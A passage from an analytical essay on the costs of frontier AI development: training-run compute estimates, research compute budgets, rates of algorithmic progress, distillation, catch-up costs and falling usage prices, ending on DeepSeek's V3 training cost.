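| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Bits per number | 8 | 16 |
| H100s' worth of compute | 50,000 | 25,000 |

No single change is extreme, but together they cut the estimated compute by a factor of four. At the example's prices, the estimated cost falls only by about half, from about $210 million to about $100 million, because Nesov now thinks that Anthropic trained these models with 16-bit numbers, which chips process at half the speed. Comparing FLOP totals can therefore overstate how much cheaper a run was.

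If outsiders made similar mistakes about other labs, the fivefold trend in compute and the 3.5-fold trend in cost may be too steep for recent years. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are less affected because they rest more on hardware information than on token prices. The extent of the problem depends on how much of the recent data comes from labs that keep their training compute secret, as the leading American labs mostly do.

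### The largest models may still cost more

In reply to backslashN, Nesov mainly argues that Anthropic's statement allows for some much larger runs, with more than 10^26 FLOP used for the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models below the limit would then be earlier ones, such as Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.

Before the disclosure, Nesov (2026), in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, guessed that a leading model of 2026, probably Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Afterwards, Nesov used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative figure for Fable 5. That much compute would cost about $420 million at the example's prices, which is less than Grok 4 cost. So even if the biggest Claude models exceeded the limit, they may not have set a new cost record.

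A new record for training cost may come in 2027. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next larger model until January, and Nesov guesses that the model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost $2.1 billion on H100s at $2 an hour, or about $1.2 billion if Blackwell's advantage in purchase price carried over in full. Either way, Cottier and colleagues would be nearly right in predicting a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. But Nesov's guess deserves little weight, because it was 6 × 10^27 FLOP until the disclosure and fell by a factor of four in a day.

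Models can also build on each other's training, which makes it unclear what a single run costs. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a smaller model can stay below 10^26 FLOP because the company has already paid for a bigger one. A newcomer without the bigger model could not train the smaller one for the same price. These are guesses about particular models, but any lab that builds a family of models can save money this way.

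The disclosure also matters to people who want to monitor large training runs. backslashN worries that international agreements won't work if a developer can reach the frontier with an amount of compute that is easy to hide. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Colossus 2, the largest known data center, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI, and could in principle finish the run in two days. Nesov answers that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms have since improved threefold, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 takes more.

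### How far the claim survives

The cost of the most expensive known training run rose about threefold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and the hardware for much larger runs now exists. But in 2026 some models advanced the frontier of capability at a lower training cost than a competitor's model from the year before, so a lab can have one of the best models without doing the largest training run.

Training costs may still be rising within a single lab. Anthropic's limit is an upper bound, so the cost of a run could have risen from about $30 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to just under $140 million in the autumn of 2026. That would be growth of about 2.6-fold a year, close to the trend up to 2023. Growth would be slower for runs that used much less than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure shows that Anthropic's runs stayed much cheaper than most people thought, but not that they stopped getting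 more expensive.

Labs may not put every saving into a larger final run. They can also spend the money on finding better algorithms, which makes the cost of the final run a poor measure of what it costs to compete. A run of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million equals about 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

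## The research budget behind a frontier model

A company trying to match Anthropic would need much more money than one training run costs. It would first have to work out which methods to use, and that takes most of a lab's research compute. Researchers test an idea on small models, then on larger ones to see whether the improvement holds. They use existing models to generate synthetic data for training new ones. By 2026, AI agents were writing code and monitoring experiments, which also uses compute.

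### The growth of the compute bill

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

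If most of Anthropic's final runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP, their cost grew at most about 2.6-fold a year between early 2025 and autumn 2026. Final runs have therefore probably taken up a shrinking share of the company's compute spending.

Part of the recent growth came from higher prices. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier, with $9.9 billion of it in the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute rose to 58% of revenue that quarter, up from 48% the quarter before by Sacra's figures. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

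If the short-term compute cost twice as much as the same computing under a long contract, Anthropic would have paid about $7.4 billion at long-contract prices, still 65% more than in an average quarter of the first half. A little over half of the increase in spending would then have come from extra computing and the rest from the higher price.

### Research and serving customers

The total bill overstates what a newcomer needs for research because it includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI separates research costs from serving costs for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, summarised by Longterm Wiki.

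| Company and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from the documents both companies published when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are less certain. Epoch AI took them from press reports of the company's projections, and calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. But they are consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed since. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter if the year's total was $6.8 billion. An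 increase from there to the $4.5 billion it averaged per quarter in early 2026 is plausible.

According to Downing's account of Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If nearly all the rest was research, Anthropic spent around $6 billion on research compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. Research also took a larger share of the bill than before, even though the company had many more customers.

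Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that labs disclose how they allocate compute and includes a first set of the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in the week of July 13 to 20, AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute and safety work about 6%. Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't measure the split between research and customer use, and one week may not be typical.

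Still, 12% amounts to a lot of money at a lab of this size. If research took two thirds of the third-quarter bill and spending was even through the quarter, AI-driven research cost Anthropic about $60 million that week. That is twice the $30 million assumed earlier for the final run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Experiments cost more than final runs

Denain and Wu estimate the share of research compute that goes into final runs. For the two Chinese companies, they took total research spending from the listing documents and applied the cost formula to the models each company released, allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release. The last column below shows the research compute that these shares imply for a $140 million run of 10^26 FLOP.

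| Company | Final runs as a share of research compute spending | Research compute behind $140 million of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $1.46 billion |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $1.14 billion |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $620 million |

OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on research compute as either Chinese company, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three. The shares in the table imply that research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues assumed 1.2 to 4 times. The two ranges aren't fully comparable, because a company's spending on research compute also covers work on later models. Even so, a newcomer that budgeted with the older range could easily run out of money.

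MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, though that is too low because the total still includes the cost of researching them. Final runs also account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix bugs or prepare the next test.

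Anthropic's numbers fit the same pattern. At the prices used earlier, five runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion, depending on utilisation, out of roughly $6 billion of research compute in half a year. Its largest models may have cost more per run than these, but most of its models cost less.

If followers can skip many of the leaders' experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the cost of experimenting. A lab that hears about a rival's method still has to find out how to make it work.

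### Whether new methods need large budgets

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements in pretraining. Each improvement was used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3, two leading open-weight models, or in the earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments described in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

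Many of the 36 improvements took very little compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The same experiments would now cost under $60 at the earlier example's $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the Transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or less than $900 at the same rates. A quarter of the improvements needed negligible compute, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so testing them didn't require a full training run. Some of these needed many chips at once for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

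Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. They could have developed about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s. An organisation with a very small budget could therefore have found many of the methods that frontier models use.

These figures cover only the experiments in the published papers. Barnett's method leaves out failed ideas and most of the later work of checking whether an improvement still helps in a much larger model. If a hundred ideas fail for each one that works, the search costs about a hundred times as much as the successful experiment. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. It counts every improvement equally, so the half that was impossible under the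 limits may have mattered more or less than the other half.

Compute use also rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) among improvements that needed a significant number of operations. Barnett puts growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year and concludes that cheaper compute can't be the only reason for the rise. At these rates, the cost of the experiments in a typical paper would have roughly doubled each year. Barnett expects median compute use to reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $1.4 million at the example's prices. A start-up could afford several experiments of that size, but probably not hundreds of failed ones.

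Epoch AI argues that big labs also have an advantage in research because some methods, including the Transformer, save more compute the larger the training run. A big lab gains more from these methods, and a small lab may never train a model large enough to find out how good its own idea is. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. However, these companies also pay for the best researchers, so their record doesn't show how much of their success comes from compute.

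One counterexample is DeepSeek, which developed 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for its V3 model, although companies are more likely to use and cite their own work. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of compute can push a lab to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a lab doing bigger runs loses more when such an idea fails. It seems a lab can find one good method cheaply but needs a large budget to keep finding new ones and prove that they work at scale.

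### More experiments instead of larger runs

Cheaper chips could therefore raise the cost of staying at the frontier even if final training runs stop getting more expensive. Labs would use the cheaper compute to run more experiments, which would lead to better algorithms. Competitors would have to find improvements equally fast, so the research budget needed to stay at the frontier would keep rising.

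Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that shows how this could happen:

research progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. The formula reflects that research needs both labour, to come up with ideas, and compute, to test them.

Suppose each unit of progress is worth the same amount v to the lab, and its labour L is fixed. If compute costs p per unit, the lab gains most by buying this much:

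research compute = L × (0.45v/p)^(1/0.55)

When the price of compute halves, the lab buys 3.5 times as much and spends 76% more on it. If the lab's labour doubles while the price stays the same, it buys twice as much compute, so its spending on compute also doubles.

The first of these results supports the revised argument, but it follows from the assumptions. With labour fixed, this is the power formula again with b = 0.45, so compute spending always rises when the price falls. If the lab instead has a fixed budget for staff and compute together, under the same formula it spends 45% of that budget on compute whatever the price. And if each researcher can plan and interpret only ten experiments a month, the lab runs the same experiments at the lower price and its compute spending falls.

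AI agents make that last case less likely because they give a lab more labour to use its compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI adds that its available compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the main cause of the increase.

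The agents are a growing expense. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. That is about five times the typical pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, which Epoch AI gives as roughly $350,000. Running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

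In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether such agents speed up progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

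Tadepalli thinks AI deserves less than half of the credit for the acceleration. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and the extra compute produces part of the acceleration. In the formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. If Tadepalli is right, better AI agents make it more expensive to keep up in research, because a rival needs the extra compute as well as the agents.

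Security restrictions at OpenAI in August 2026 gave some evidence of how useful extra research compute is. For a week, the company's use of chips for reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest class of models, fell by 59%. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving other work onto the chips, so they clearly had more experiments waiting. But OpenAI was paying for the chips anyway, which made even experiments of little value worth running. The episode doesn't show that those experiments would have justified buying more chips.

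There is also no good evidence that falling prices caused research budgets to grow. Chip rents rose for much of 2026, yet Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was more than double its average for the previous two quarters. A larger potential reward explains this growth better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to future compute.

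In Tullock's contest, the price of compute doesn't affect total spending, whether labs compete through experiments or through larger final training runs. The budget for staying at the frontier has very probably risen, but cheaper compute seems to have been a minor cause.

### Evidence that would refute the revised argument

If a lab stayed among the leaders for two or three years on a flat research compute budget, without training on its rivals' outputs, that would be strong evidence that the required budget isn't rising. The lab couldn't train on those outputs because a lab that depends on a leader's models can't replace the leader. Growth in the leaders' own spending isn't enough to show that the required budget is rising, because they may be spending more than they need to.

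The effect of price needs a different test. Under the revised argument, labs will spend more on research compute if chip rents fall in 2027 while their revenue and funding hold steady. If rents halve and labs buy less than twice as much research compute, their spending on it falls and the argument is wrong. To run this test, outsiders would need figures for each lab's research compute in dollars and chip-hours, separate from the compute used to serve customers. Regular disclosures of the kind Anthropic proposes could supply much of this.

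Labs might also run out of experiments worth running and start giving up chips they can afford. Anthropic returned some chips to SpaceX in late 2026, but SpaceX was charging at least $11 an hour at the time. A lab turning down H100s at $1 an hour would be much better evidence that labs no longer use more compute for research when it gets cheaper.

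## Why matching an earlier frontier keeps getting cheaper

A developer that only wants to match the frontier of a year or two ago can skip much of the research that the leaders pay for. Its catch-up cost, the current cost of training a model as capable as an earlier frontier model, falls every year. Cheaper chips account for a fairly small part of that decline.

The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example cost $140 million. If chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold in a year, repeating the run exactly a year later would cost $94 million. A follower can match its performance for even less, because better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed. A follower can also skip some experiments by copying ideas, and experiments can cost several times as much as the final run.

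Followers can also save money by using a model that someone else has already trained. They can train their own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, because a model usually learns more from those outputs than from ordinary web pages. They can also download an open-weight model and adapt it, paying only for the additional training.

These savings are hard to separate. For example, when a developer matches an old model by distilling a newer one, some estimates count the whole saving as algorithmic progress.

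### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is usually expressed as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this factor at 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. Matching the example model after two years takes a ninth of the original operations if the factor is 3, and one 3,600th if it is 60.

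The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others that covers only pretraining, for models from 2012 to 2023. Its statistical model assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, and therefore that all labs have equally good algorithms on any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the paper's authors admits that this second assumption is clearly false and cites an argument that the true rate could be much slower. With updated data, the figure's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

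*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures close to 3. One is Amodei's guess of about 4 in 2025. The other comes from a study of the cost of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about 6. They begin by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using models that took several of the same tests to work out which tests are harder. Their formula then relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

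C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute when its developer keeps the same methods and data, and b is the quality of those methods and data. Ho and colleagues measured k on three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed C fell each year by a factor of

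e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The same rise in b gives a factor of 4.4 with k at 0.20, the value for Llama 2, and about 12 with k at 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1. Recalculating b for each family as well gives estimates from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the main calculation, but including them gives about 5, so distillation doesn't explain the difference from the earlier paper. If they follow the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, they get about 9.

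The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI chose a level on an index of benchmark scores, then found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. It drew a line through these models and took the slope as the rate of progress.

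Twelve levels had enough models to fit a line. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. But the slopes ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and leaving out the steepest one lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold.

### Does the 60-fold figure depend on wasteful models?

A reader on LessWrong objected that the result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the first model to reach a level of performance is trained inefficiently, the next one to reach it makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold that week. In a more extreme example from Epoch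 AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 240-million-fold improvement a year.

The objection was only partly right. Without Llama 3.1 405B and the Grok models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the claim that the result depended on these models, but still considered the method unreliable. By the end of the discussion the two sides had similar forecasts. MIRI's analyst expected the compute needed to fall 20-fold over the next year, and the reader expected it to fall about 13-fold.

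The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 paper measures how much pretraining has improved, while MIRI estimates how cheaply somebody can match an existing model by any means, including distillation and later stages of training. MIRI's measure is the relevant one for a follower, so 3 is probably too low for catch-up. But 60 is probably too high, because developers can tune their models for existing benchmarks, which makes a small new model look closer to a large old one than it is in general use.

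Epoch AI's best guess is about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That seems a reasonable middle figure, although it rests more on judgement than on any single calculation.

### Better data and larger scale

If methods became ten times more efficient every year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the gap, since developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models.

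Better data reduces compute costs but can itself be expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. A follower that buys similar data loses part of its savings on compute. Estimates that count only computing operations leave out this expense.

Scale may explain another large part. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from small models and surveyed the literature for others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. However, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale, from 6.3 times the efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16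 FLOP.

A developer training a small model for a narrow job may therefore save much less than the headline rates, while one matching a large general model gets more of the benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to 10^23 FLOP to explain most of the historical gain.

### How much of the fall comes from chips

If algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of a each year and chips make each operation 1.49 times cheaper, the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 1.49 × a. Because the two savings multiply, their logarithms add up, which gives a way to divide the total between them:

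chips' share = ln(1.49) ÷ (ln(1.49) + ln(a))

For the estimate of 6, this is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 1.79), or 18%. The table also shows the cost of matching the $140 million model after one year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of matching after one year | Chips' share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3-fold | $31 million | 27% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $16 million | 18% |
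| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | $9 million | 15% |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | $6 million | 13% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | $1.6 million | 9% |

On every estimate, cheaper chips account for the smaller part of the fall in the cost of catching up. If chips stopped getting cheaper for a year, a follower would pay $47 million instead of $31 million at the threefold rate, and $23 million instead of $16 million at the sixfold rate. Even then, the follower would save most of the original $140 million.

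Chips have contributed even less for some developers that rent them. A developer that kept renting H100s on one-year contracts gained 27% more computing per dollar over three years, which accounts for only about 7% of the fall in catch-up cost at the threefold rate. Progress at that rate also offsets the 38% rise in one-year rents between October 2025 and March 2026 in less than four months.

Falling catch-up costs also make a permanent disadvantage in chip prices matter less. If the cost of catching up falls ninefold a year, as it does with the estimate of 6, a Chinese buyer of H20s, who gets a third as much computing per dollar as an H100 buyer, can afford a given model about six months later on the same budget. This assumes the H20 buyer can get enough chips, which export controls may prevent.

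Cheaper chips may also contribute indirectly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which bring larger gains at larger scale. If labs became more efficient partly by training larger models, cheaper chips account for some of that gain. But most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, so this indirect contribution is probably modest.

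### Copying ideas

A follower benefits just from learning that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative, so the actual ratio could be quite different.

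Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. By Epoch AI's estimates, the team used about half as much compute, 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP compared with 3 × 10^21. But RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

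Copying an idea also takes time, while the leaders keep improving. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

Leading developers try to make catching up harder. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But ideas still spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs.

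Economists have measured such spillovers in other industries. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor guide to savings on compute, but Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### How distillation works, and how well

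DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated by R1, roughly 4 billion tokens. It started with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, so it did not have to pay for pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, one pass over this data takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That costs about $1,100 at the example's prices.

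The scores below are for AIME (a mathematics contest for school students), MATH (a collection of competition problems) and GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
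| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA, where the smallest model does little better than the 25% it could get by guessing. Epoch AI finds that the apparent reduction in pretraining compute needed for a given score also varies widely, from several-fold on GPQA to orders of magnitude on MATH.

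The evidence is thinner for a model that has to be good at many things. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

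Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its range of abilities. Claims of much larger savings are often based on a narrow set of benchmarks, on which distilled models tend to look better than they are.

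These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, but only because the teacher already existed. A follower can reasonably ignore the teacher's compute when another company has paid for it, but the industry as a whole can't. A follower that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build the better model.

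A follower also needs access to the leader's model. Buying enough output costs little compared with frontier training. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of distilling Claude through at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could have yielded 100 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's Fable 5, that would cost $5 million. But a leader can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, forcing followers to learn from a weaker one.

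Distillation doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning either. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, argues that a model needs a lot of its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks. So a follower still has to build practice environments, such as software projects with automatic tests, and pay for the compute to use them.

Open weights can save a follower more money than distillation can, because the follower gets a finished model instead of a set of examples. But this saving depends on what other companies publish, and they change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was planning to keep its next generation of models closed at release, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu became more open,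 releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly after DeepSeek's success.

### Which savings help the leaders too

All these savings make an earlier frontier cheaper to reach. They help a follower gain on today's leaders only to the extent that the leaders can't also use them. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both become nine times more efficient, the follower can easily train last year's best model, but it still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

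Cheaper chips and published algorithms help the leaders at least as much as they help followers. The leaders also get ideas from others by reading academic papers, examining open models and hiring researchers from smaller labs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps companies with little compute much more than it helps their richer rivals.

Distillation is the main exception. A leader can use it to make cheaper versions of its own models, and may distill a product from a larger model that it doesn't sell. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3 may have been distilled partly from GPT-4.5. But the leader has to pay for the larger model, while a follower can use one that someone else has paid for. If distillation cuts the follower's compute needs fourfold and does nothing for the leader's next frontier run, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold.

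The fourfold figure is an illustration, but it fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The advantage also shrinks as the follower catches up, because a model can learn less from a teacher that is only slightly better.

### The price of using a model

The price of AI services is the price of using existing models, so its fall doesn't show that frontier models are getting cheaper to train. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A customer who pays a fraction of a cent for an answer contributes very little to the cost of training, and the price would be just as low even if no other developer could afford to train such a model.

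*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA's hardest questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

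Prices fall 75-fold a year when a capability is new, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Part of the fall would then come from shrinking profit margins, which don't affect what a follower pays to train its model.

Training and usage costs can even move in opposite directions, because a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer. According to MIRI, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it cost about as much per token and used many more tokens per answer, so it was more expensive to use. Estimates of catch-up cost based only on training include the saving but not the higher cost of use.

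The trend in the price of use also depends on how it is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, they had roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Much of the difference between Zhu's and Roodman's results is probably because Zhu's index covers a broad range of models, while Roodman looks for the cheapest one that can do the job.

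Falling prices reduce a follower's reward for catching up. At the initial rate that Roodman and Bye found, the price of a capability falls by almost 90% in six months. A follower that catches up at that point may have spent far less on training than the leader, but it has to recover that money while charging about a ninth of the leader's original price. On Zhu's broader measure, the price would have fallen by only about 30%, so the follower's prospects depend a good deal on whether its customers buy the cheapest model that can do the job.

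## How close fast followers come, and what they spend

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company catching up on a small budget. In December 2024 it released V3, which came close to the leading American models on some tasks and, by the company's own account, cost about $6 million to train. A month later it released R1, which added reasoning skills to V3. R1 drew worldwide attention, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%.

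### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek's figure of $5.58 million covers only V3's final training run. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out the cost of research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data.

The $5.58 million figure is believable as the price of V3's final training run. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.58 million buys 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip would have needed to average about a third of an H100's peak speed to finish the run. That is near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for other Chinese developers. Amodei also took the figure at face value, while noting that outsiders can check the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

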